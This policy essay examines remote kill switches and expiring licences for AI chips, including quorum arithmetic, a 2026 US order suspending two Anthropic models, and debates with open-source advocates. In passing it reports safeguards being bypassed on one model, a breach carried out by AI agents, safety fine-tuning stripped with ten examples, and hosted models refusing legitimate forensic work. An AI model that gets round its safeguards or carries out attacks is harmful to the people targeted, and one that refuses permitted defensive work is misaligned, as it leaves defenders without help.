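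Export controls limit which chips a country can buy, but expiring licences would also give whoever issues them power over the chips the country already has.

Suppose Brazil has 50,000 licensed accelerators, which its banks use to detect fraud and its hospitals use to read scans, and the United States alone signs the licences. During a trade dispute, Washington could threaten to stop renewing them. With one-day licences and a two-day reserve, chips in constant use would stop within three days. Brazil would need far longer to replace them, so the threat might work even if Washington never carried it out.

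Ansari considers this kind of leverage the main objection to disabling chips remotely, ahead of any technical difficulty. Several researchers have suggested requiring a group of independent countries to agree before anyone disables a chip. According to Ansari, nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

China objected before any such lock existed. On 31 July 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, according to TRT World. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It told Nvidia to explain the risk and provide documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons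 Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

The regulator's claim that remote shutdown was already mature is hard to believe, since no prototype of a tamper-resistant kill switch in a modern accelerator is publicly known. China also wants its data centres to buy domestic chips, which gives it a reason to cast doubt on American ones. But the episode is strong evidence that foreign governments would distrust chips with a real kill switch. A few proposals in Congress were enough to prompt an official inquiry, and a working switch would justify the suspicion.

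Fear of losing customers to other suppliers might keep an authoriser from threatening a large buyer such as Brazil. It would protect a small country less, because the authoriser would hardly notice the lost business.

### Cutting off opponents and rivals at home

Sastry and colleagues generally favour using chips to govern AI, but they warn that the same tools could infringe civil liberties and entrench the powerful, including authoritarian regimes. Companies might also influence the regulator and use its powers against their competitors. The danger grows as more of a country's work comes to depend on AI. A newspaper that loses its chips today can still print, but that may be harder if it relies on AI to translate articles, search documents and defend its website.

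Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving consumer hardware out of such schemes and writing safeguards into law. These safeguards include court review, public reports, whistle-blower protection and internal inspectors who can investigate the regulator.

O'Gara and colleagues also want protections against government abuse built into any hardware mechanism, but they say it is unclear how much such mechanisms would add to existing government digital surveillance. That is a fair point about mechanisms that monitor chips, but a kill switch could also let a government stop a newspaper from working, which reading its emails does not do by itself.

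Some supporters of chip controls think the talk of dictatorship is exaggerated. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan calls on the United States and China to jointly and temporarily pause frontier AI research, according to Semafor. Either government would eventually be able to halt the chips in data centres at any time. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He compares its chip rules to American rules on medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He writes that those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not turned the country into a police state.

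The comparison works well for registers and inspections, but less well for an off switch. A drug regulator can close a factory but cannot make the pills in a patient's cupboard stop working. Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and omit those that spread it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best recent example of a government suddenly stopping a leading AI model, though it involved no chip lock. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, as Mayer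 Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported ability to attack computers gave the second ground some factual basis. But the firm calls the order unprecedented because it covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

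Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says other public models could also find. The company had an interest in making the problem sound small.

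Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody had explained why the order applied only to Anthropic. Some people suspected that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The government may have had evidence it could not share, but when an order is secret, the public cannot tell whether it is a security measure or a punishment.

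On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later he told Anthropic that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. One customer, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, arguing, among other things, that the government had exceeded its legal powers. According to Mayer Brown, the customer was still seeking a ruling at the end of the month.

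The government stopped two models worldwide on the day it sent the letter, did not disclose its reasons, and restored access for selected customers first. This is not proven abuse, but an authoriser with keys to the chips could do the same to people who run open-weight models on their own machines, without needing any company to comply. Those people would also be less able to resist than Anthropic, which had lawyers, a public platform and millions of disappointed users.

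Foreign customers also had reason to take note. Tech Policy Press later wrote of the "surprise revelation of an effective kill switch for US AI", apparently referring to this episode. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The same conditions would be a sensible minimum for refusing a chip licence.

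### Stolen and lost keys

A thief with the authoriser's only key could sign licences for stolen chips. In Petrie's design for security blocks, the thief could keep doing this for the rest of the chips' lives, because their public key is permanent. If a fire destroyed the only copy of the key, honest owners would be worse off than after a theft, because nobody could sign another licence and every chip would stop for good once its allowance ran out. The authoriser could keep backup copies, but each one would be another copy that thieves could steal.

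Several signatories could share control instead of a single authoriser. Petrie suggests that a chip could require several independent bodies to agree before it runs. Designers of FlexHEG have proposed licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments.

Suppose that n signatories each hold one key and that a valid licence needs k signatures. The number k is called the quorum. The chips stop if so many signatories refuse that fewer than k are left:

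refusals needed to halt the chips = n − k + 1

If a licence needs all three signatures, one refusal blocks it. If it needs two of the three, two refusals are needed to block it. If it needs only one, all three signatories must refuse.

The same arithmetic governs theft and loss. A thief has to steal k keys to sign a licence, while the chips stop for good if n − k + 1 keys are lost. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of signatories, a rule that makes theft harder makes loss more dangerous. Suppose that each key has a 1% chance a year of being stolen and the same chance of being lost for good, independently of the others. Over five years, the chances are:

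| Signatures needed | A thief can license chips | Lost keys stop every chip for good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three signatories to sign is the obvious compromise. The figures would be worse if all three bought their equipment from one supplier, since a single flaw could then expose every key.

### Wrongful halts and missed ones

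Signatories can also refuse without losing a key. One might misread the evidence, have a computer failure, or refuse in order to extract a concession. Suppose that each of three signatories wrongly refuses with an independent 1% chance each week, and that licences last a week. Under a three-of-three rule, the chips run all year only if no signatory refuses in any of the 52 weeks:

chance of a wrongful halt = 1 − 0.99^(3 × 52) ≈ 79%

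On average, every chip would be idle for about 11 days a year. Under a two-of-three rule, at least two signatories have to refuse in the same week:

chance each week = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

chance in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^52 ≈ 1.5%

A 1% chance each week is pessimistic, since it means each signatory wrongly refuses about once every two years. But even at 0.1%, the three-of-three rule would cause a wrongful halt in about 14% of years.

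The two-of-three rule works less well when a halt is needed, because signatories may doubt the evidence or hesitate over the harm a blanket halt would cause. The next table shows the chance of a halt in a real emergency if each signatory independently has an 80% or 50% chance of refusing to renew in time.

| Signatures needed | Wrongful halt within a year | Halt in an emergency, if each refuses 80% of the time | Halt in an emergency, if each refuses 50% of the time |
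|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 79% | 99% | 87.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.5% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.005% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.05% | 94% | 50% |

If signatories are fairly good at recognising emergencies, five with a quorum of three do better than three with a quorum of two, both at avoiding wrongful halts and at stopping chips when necessary. If each has only an even chance of acting in time, the two extra signatories don't help in an emergency. If they usually fail to act, the group of five is less likely to halt the chips than the group of three.

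Real signatories would not decide independently. If two of the three were close allies of the third and followed its lead, that country could stop the chips by itself, and Brazil would be no safer than before. A signatory might also want the dangerous model to keep running, perhaps because its own army uses it, and would then always sign. Under the two-of-three rule, both of the others would have to refuse to stop the chips, which would happen 64% of the time if each refuses 80% of the time. Under the three-of-three rule, one refusal would be enough, so the chips would stop 96% of the time.

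Sastry and colleagues observe that requiring everyone's agreement can spread power, but can also give each party with a veto enormous power. Under the three-of-three rule, a signatory that can stop all the chips by refusing to sign can demand something in return for its signature.

Plan A deliberately accepts this danger. It aims for a deal that doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other, so either can halt the chips if it thinks the other is cheating. If the switch worked through weekly licences, both countries would have to approve each one (a two-of-two rule). If each country had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing in any given week, the chips would be wrongly halted at least once in about 65% of years. Requiring approval from only one country (a one-of-two rule) would prevent almost all of those halts, but either country could then keep the chips running against the other's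 wishes. Other countries would hold no key under either rule.

Automation could also leave the chips running in an emergency. A dead-man's switch is meant to stop the chips whenever the signatories do nothing. But if 100,000 chips need a new licence every day, software will have to sign the licences, and it will keep signing until somebody stops it. The chips would therefore keep running if the signatories couldn't agree on what to do.

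Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs "speculative" and knows of no prototype. Open questions include who should sign, how to manage the keys, and what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a power cut in one capital could help stop chips worldwide, but if it counts as consent, an attacker could prevent a halt by cutting a signatory's connection.

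### Buterin's switch for every chip at once

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has proposed a scheme in which nobody could single out one user. His January 2025 essay *d/acc* describes a trusted component that manufacturers would add to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties.

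The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not authorise a favoured company's chips or stop a critic's without doing the same to everybody's. Buterin adds an optional safeguard, in which devices would also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can rewrite. This would prevent the bodies from secretly sending signatures to a friend during a halt.

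Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare for more powerful AI. He repeated this aim in December 2025 when he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. In the essay, he says he would support such a switch only if he were convinced the world needed something stronger than legal liability for the harm AI does.

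If total computing power doubled every nine months and every new chip had the lock, a halt could shut down 90% of it about two and a half years after the first locked chips went on sale, and 99% after about five years. If 3% of production stayed outside the scheme, a halt could never shut down more than 97% of total computing power.

A signature that works on every chip can't include a nonce from one particular chip, so each chip needs another way to reject old signatures. It could store the week of the last signature it used and accept only signatures for later weeks. But an owner could leave a chip unused for a year, save the 52 sets of signatures published in that time, and use them one after another during a halt. To prevent this, the chip would need a protected clock, like the battery-powered one possible in a FlexHEG enclosure.

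### Which abuses the scheme prevents

The scheme would prevent the most obvious abuses because all devices would share a signature. Washington could not shut down only Brazil's chips, and a president could not shut down only a newspaper's. A government would also find it technically difficult to exempt its own army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. An army could still order chips without the lock. Buterin suggests random hardware inspections, but inspectors would have the most trouble getting into military sites.

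Because all three bodies must approve each licence, any one of them could still stop all the chips or threaten to do so. If licences were weekly and each body had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, the chips would wrongly stop at least once in the same 79% of years. Requiring only two of the three approvals would largely solve this, but more emergencies would be missed. If all three bodies had their headquarters in one country, its government could put pressure on all of them at once.

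Stopping everyone would also hurt some countries more than others. A country with many old accelerators or a chip industry outside the scheme could keep much of its AI running during a halt. If it had influence over one of the three bodies, it could press that body to refuse, weakening its rivals while appearing to treat everyone equally.

Buterin describes the switch as a temporary measure with gaps. He expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later, and he doesn't want kill switches in laptops. A small open-weight model may be able to run on a laptop much sooner than that.

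### The price of treating every chip alike

The three bodies cannot withhold signatures from a single target, which protects a newspaper but also protects a criminal group. If the group ran an open-weight model on 500 diverted accelerators, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping every locked chip in the world. They would almost certainly not do that, so the group would keep receiving valid signatures every week.

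Several other shutdown plans depend on treating some chips differently from others. An authoriser might refuse licences to chips that fail a location check, to a named customer, or to a data centre that ignores a legal order. After a blanket halt, it might restore hospitals' chips first. Buterin's scheme allows none of this, so it suits a worldwide pause on advanced AI much better than action against one model or one group of users.

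A designer could try to make it harder to cut off a single holder than to halt every chip by having each chip check two permissions. All chips would share a weekly signature that needed two of three signatories, and each holder would also need an individual licence from any one of the three. Every chip would halt if two signatories refused to sign the weekly signature, but cutting off a single holder would require all three to refuse a licence. Three rival governments might agree to refuse one to a gang that attacks hospitals. They would be less likely to agree to refuse one to a newspaper in one country, though they might if the newspaper had embarrassed all three.

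The individual licence would do little against a state that one of the signatories wanted to protect, because that signatory would keep signing. It would also bring back much of the risk of abuse, so any refusal would need a published reason and a court that could reverse it quickly. Even the five days that the AI Kill Switch Act allows for reconsidering an order would be too long for a hospital whose chips had stopped by mistake.

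All of these protections could disappear if the check were in firmware. A government could order the manufacturer to sign an update that accepted separate signatures for separate users, turning a scheme that treated all chips alike into a selective one. The manufacturer could prevent this by wiring the check into the chip's circuits, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it or replace a signatory that proved untrustworthy.

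## Objections from open-source advocates, and the replies

Open-source advocates want people to be able to run, study and change software on their own machines. A chip that needs an outsider's permission conflicts with that, however well the keys are protected. But many of the advocates' best-known statements are about open-weight models or laws that impose shutdown requirements on developers, so they apply to chip locks only indirectly.

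### What the advocates have said

Reason reports that after the July breach, Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender". In 2023, Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, though both statements were about models rather than chips.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more worried about regulation. In July, he warned in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that policy could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". He had seen earlier waves of hostility to open models, but this time the government had already acted against comparable closed models, presumably a reference to the June order against Anthropic. Open releases had not stopped by the end of October, when Mistral published the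 weights of Large 4.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raises an objection more relevant to chip locks. Discussing the AI Kill Switch Act, he told Reason that a government-mandated kill switch over any information technology is extraordinarily dangerous if someone abuses it. He also thinks heavy-handed rules on content raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment. His objection would apply at least as strongly to a switch in the user's own chip.

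Supporters of open technology disagree about shutdown switches in chips. Nvidia, which Toh and Jain list with Meta and Hugging Face among the companies that favour open weights, opposes chip kill switches outright. It has a commercial interest in both positions, since people who run open models on their own machines have to buy chips. Vitalik Buterin campaigns for decentralised technology but is open to a pause switch in industrial hardware.

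### Who should control a computer?

The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave a well-known version of the ownership argument in his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*. He pointed out that an ordinary computer can run any program, and that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those an authority dislikes. A government that insists on blocking certain programs will therefore end up requiring computers that secretly watch and overrule their owners. Doctorow was mainly discussing copyright locks, but he expected other industries to ask for the same controls.

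His technical point applies fully to a list of permitted models. To enforce the list, the machine would have to inspect what its owner runs and refuse some of it, and the owner couldn't be allowed to turn this off. A plain usage licence needs no inspection, but it still overrules the owner, and it can't block some models while allowing others.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed an "owner override" in 2003, when the computer industry was planning chips that could attest to the software on a machine. The override would let owners choose what their computers reported, which would protect someone from a website that refused to serve an unapproved browser. But it would also let a criminal group report that its diverted accelerators had the latest firmware. An authoriser that relies on attestation can't allow an owner override, so no compromise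 on this point would satisfy both sides.

The objection is to off switches that the user doesn't control. Reber rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's remote wipe because the wipe is an optional feature that the user controls. A company could consistently want a switch to disable its own chips if they were stolen and still refuse to give the government one.

Supporters of chip controls reply that the rules would fall on data centres, not on people's own computers. Scott Alexander makes this argument in his Astral Codex Ten essay on Plan A. He says an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone is very unlikely to contain one. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, and nobody could do that secretly.

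This answers the objection well for training, but one good desktop may be enough to run a model that is already public. Alexander also acknowledges that Plan A might eventually affect consumer hardware. If production were on track to reach about twice its current level, the plan might limit sales or require redesigned chips that can't train AI. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

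Reports have differed on whether the Chip Security Act would cover consumer hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excluded it, whereas Tom's Hardware reported that the sponsors' language would cover some high-end consumer GPUs. The June 2026 text covers only data-centre products, but owners of powerful home computers have some reason to watch the wording.

### Right-to-compute laws

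Some American legislators want to make control of one's computer a legal right. Montana was the first state to enact a "Right to Compute Act" (MultiState, *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, 2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 17 April 2025 (Journal of Cyber Policy, *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law*, 2025).

The Act protects the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. The state may restrict either only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's examples include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy.

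Montana's Act probably wouldn't prevent a chip lock. A lock would most likely come from federal law, which overrides state law where the two conflict. The Act also restricts only government, so Nvidia could still choose to sell locked chips. Even if Montana ran the scheme, stopping a gang that was attacking hospitals would be a compelling interest, and the gang's use of its chips would be unlawful anyway. A court might object more to turning off every accelerator in the state, which is hard to describe as narrowly tailored.

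ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged New Hampshire to become the second state with a right-to-compute law. The conservative lobbying group argued that many state AI laws threaten free expression and property rights. The bill had a similar exception for compelling government interests. After a House vote in March 2026 and a Senate vote in May, it went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

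### Do defenders need open models?

The July breach gave advocates a practical example of why open weights matter. Hugging Face first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left its systems during the analysis.

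OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun the forensic work with its own open-source models when the two companies made contact. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the usefulness of open ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also says the hosted models failed because their providers could not tell an attacker from someone responding to an attack.

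Advocates can fairly conclude that some defenders need a capable model they can use without a provider's permission. Providers could give verified security teams accounts with fewer refusals. That would have helped with the blocked requests, but the defenders would still have had to send the attacker's data and the credentials to an outside company.

Whether chip locks would have hurt Hugging Face depends on their design. A licensing scheme would not have interfered if licences were being renewed normally. Even if a blanket halt had begun that day, one-day licences with a two-day reserve would have left enough time for work that took hours. A list of permitted models would have been a bigger problem, because an American authoriser might well have left a Chinese model off it.

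The same model could also have helped an attacker. When Hugging Face wrote its account, it did not yet know which model was behind the breach, but it noted that no usage policy restrained the attacker, whichever model it was. This one incident shows that open models can help defenders, but it does not show that they help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, and said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

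Smaller organisations might be able to follow this advice without a data centre. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a group without large servers could do the same analysis, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four DGX Sparks. If so, locks on data-centre chips would affect neither defenders nor attackers who use that hardware.

### Would approval favour large companies?

Approval usually has a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more users. If getting a model approved costs $50,000 in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with ten million users pays half a cent per user, while a developer with 1,000 users pays $50 per user and may give up. A developer that publishes a new version every week would have to pay the $50,000 every week.

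Thierer adds that companies may do only what an official standard requires, "as opposed to competing on safety". Large companies can also influence what the standard requires. If one chipmaker owned the lock technology, rivals might have to license it or lose access to the market.

Toh and Jain would avoid much of this burden by dividing models into three tiers. Anyone could access small educational models, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business could require registration, and only vetted organisations could access the most capable ones. An independent body would assign each model to a tier. This system would spare a teacher or a student the burden, but not a small company trying to publish a model that competes with the leading ones, which is the case the advocates care about most.

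As a different remedy, Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models instead of the weights, so that any company with enough computing power could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander himself is less confident that this would work. Even if it did, a university without a large data centre could read the research but not rebuild the model, whereas today it can download one.

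The objection is much stronger against approving models than against licensing chips. If software renews every chip's licence automatically, a start-up with ten chips faces little more paperwork per chip than a cloud company with 100,000. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 5% increase would be gone in seven weeks:

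ln(1.05) / −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.14 years

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more concerned about costs. It argues that security mechanisms need extra components and power, and that even a slight loss of performance matters across a large data centre.

### Has anyone shown that open weights add enough risk?

Advocates often argue that open release should be judged only by the risk it adds to what criminals could already do with closed models, search engines and each other's help. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to Toh and Jain's summary of its report. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and benefits, including how far open and closed models differ, and compare it with set thresholds before changing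 its approach.

Closed models create some of the same dangers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service and paying less than $0.20. The July attack also came from closed models. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can at least detect such misuse and cut off the customer.

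Lambert defended open models again in April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and critics warned about an open-weight equivalent. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Lambert, 2026) argued that the critics were basing one broad recommendation on too many unknowns, and that following it could leave computer systems less well defended.

The evidence of danger has grown since NTIA's report. Open models now trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on Firefox. These results show what an attacker could do with open weights, but not how much harm the weights have added, because a criminal with a stolen account might get similar help from a closed model. The advocates are right that this comparison is still incomplete.

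However, waiting for complete evidence is more practical for model releases than for chips. A developer can decide whether to publish a model when it is ready, using the evidence available then. A lock takes years to design and years more to spread, so a government that waits for a disaster before starting will have no way to switch the chips off. Supporters of locks could therefore argue for building one now and using it only if the evidence becomes strong. Open-source advocates would answer that a government with a lock already installed will find reasons to use it, so the decision to build it also needs justification.

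### The case for not releasing

The opposing argument is strongest when it concerns only the most capable models:

1. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
2. People who have the weights can remove its safeguards, so tests of the original say little about altered copies.
3. Testers may miss a dangerous ability that someone else discovers after release.
4. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but one who wrongly publishes it can't take it back.

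Unless somebody can stop the chips, the only dependable protection is not to release such a model. Toh and Jain reach this conclusion for frontier models but accept open weights for less capable ones. They have good evidence for the first two steps of their argument. The third step is hard to deny because no test can cover everything people might try with a model.

The main weakness of this argument is that one developer's restraint doesn't bind other developers. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that most open-weight models are Chinese. He thinks an American ban on serving them would do little, but that the Chinese government could effectively stop its own companies from producing them. So the argument gives governments a reason to agree on limits, but gives a single American company less reason to hold back a model if a similar Chinese one will be public next month.

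Waiting also hurts people who have few alternatives. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. People elsewhere can download a small open model and run it locally, but without one they would depend on a foreign company. The fourth step's point that a developer can publish later is still correct, but someone who needed the model this year can't recover the lost time.

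### *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unsupervised copies. He would govern the hardware instead, so that weights could circulate widely while outsiders checked how chips were used.

His evidence for this displacement is thin. He cites an American case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, but people smuggled them because of hardware controls, which are closer to what he recommends than to what he opposes. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whose organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows workers ignoring their employers' rules, but it doesn't show what people would do without open weights.

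The proposal starts with three rules for chips that have suitable security features:

1. **Training records.** The hardware would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. **Registered installations.** The most capable models could run only in verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copies.
3. **Regular check-ins.** Chips would have to prove at intervals that they were following the rules. A missed check-in would limit what the chip could do, but would not shut it down immediately.

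Gomes says that these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but the second rule appears to do so. An open release lets anyone make another copy, so a model tied to registered installations is not open in the usual sense, even if many people can apply to run it. Because the threshold would be at roughly the level of current frontier models, the proposal is less of an alternative to restricting them than its title suggests.

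None of the three rules could halt a model after an ordinary open release. Training records come too early, and the second rule works only if the model is tied to its installations before anyone can copy it freely. The third rule would restrict a chip that missed a check-in, but a criminal group could check in on time while running the model. Elsewhere Gomes mentions two stronger tools. Licences could expire and slow down or shut off even an offline chip, and chips could limit the computing available to unverified programs. Either might reduce large-scale use, but he gives no procedure for ordering a halt or recognising a particular model.

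His enforcement procedure is also too slow to stop an attack that ends within a day, though it suits a government that is breaking a treaty. A first violation would lead to corrections and closer monitoring, a prolonged one to loss of certification, and a serious one to referral to an international body.

Gomes acknowledges that old chips would stay outside the system for years, that the scheme would depend on very few manufacturers, and that governments could use the controls to suppress research or favour certain companies. He also cites Heim's warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off switch. To limit abuse, he wants approval from several parties for any enforcement action, auditable public logs, rules that expire unless renewed, and formal seats for civil-society groups.

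He answers the problem of old chips by pointing to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals over many years. A gradual transition suits slow, cumulative harm, where each old refrigerator adds a little to the total, but a few old accelerators can run a complete copy of a dangerous model.

Gomes wants open standards for checking whether a chip follows the rules, so that no single company controls the checks. But he would let manufacturers keep the internal design of the guarantee processor private and protect it with patents for a limited time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further, arguing that FlexHEG devices must be fully open source and auditable if everyone is to trust them. Open-source advocates would presumably agree with the paper, because an open standard for messages doesn't reveal what else a closed processor can do.

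### Chip locks as the price of open release

Locks and open weights could support each other if a lock made some releases less risky. Suppose that releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, but that there is a small chance of misuse causing $1 trillion in damage. On these figures alone, release is worthwhile if:

chance of the damage < 10 / 1,000 = 1%

If a lock could prevent 60% of the damage, the limit would rise:

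10 / (1,000 × 0.4) = 2.5%

A government with such a lock could therefore accept some releases that would otherwise be too dangerous. The lock helps only against harms that need many chips. If one copy on a desktop could do all the damage, the lock would prevent almost none of it, and the limit would stay at about 1%. The locks would also have costs, and if these came to $2 billion, the 2.5% would fall to 2%.

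Another compromise would be for developers to publish encrypted weights that only approved chips can decrypt. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and several parties may have to agree before anyone can release the model. FlexHEG devices could do something similar and also require particular safeguards before a model runs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions a method called Deep-Lock, which might let only people with a key modify a model, but calls such approaches early-stage and technically demanding.

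Users could still run the model on their own premises without sending their data to a provider. But independent researchers could not examine the weights without a key, and many advocates would not call this an open release.

Encrypted weights also need a much stronger lock than usage licences do. Somebody who breaks the licence lock on one chip gets the use of one chip. Somebody who extracts decrypted weights from one chip can publish them for everyone, and they will run on any suitable hardware. Suppose that 100,000 chips can decrypt a model, and that each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 a year of giving up the weights. The chance of a leak within a year is:

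1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

After a leak, the model would be an ordinary open-weight model again, except that its developer had never agreed to release it.

Governments might also reject the bargain. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit governments because no vendor can withdraw them by changing its policy. A ministry in Brazil that downloaded a model after the June order against Anthropic would have this protection. But if the model needed licensed chips or a foreign decryption key, another country could cut it off.

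Not all supporters of chip controls offer more openness in return. Plan A would control chips and also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander admits that this would be a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that companies may stop giving models away by then because training will be too expensive. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that chips might run only approved types of AI system and that location tracking could help to recall them, according to openparliament.ca. He also wanted developers to stop building more powerful AI, so he was not proposing chip controls as a way to keep models open.

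The newsletter essay *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* considers a compromise between people worried about AI and those who want to speed it up. Its author thinks it makes sense in an ideal world but not in practical legislative politics. Open-source advocates would have particular reason to be cautious, because Congress could promise to leave open releases alone in return for locks in AI chips, and a later Congress could break that promise while the locks were still in place.
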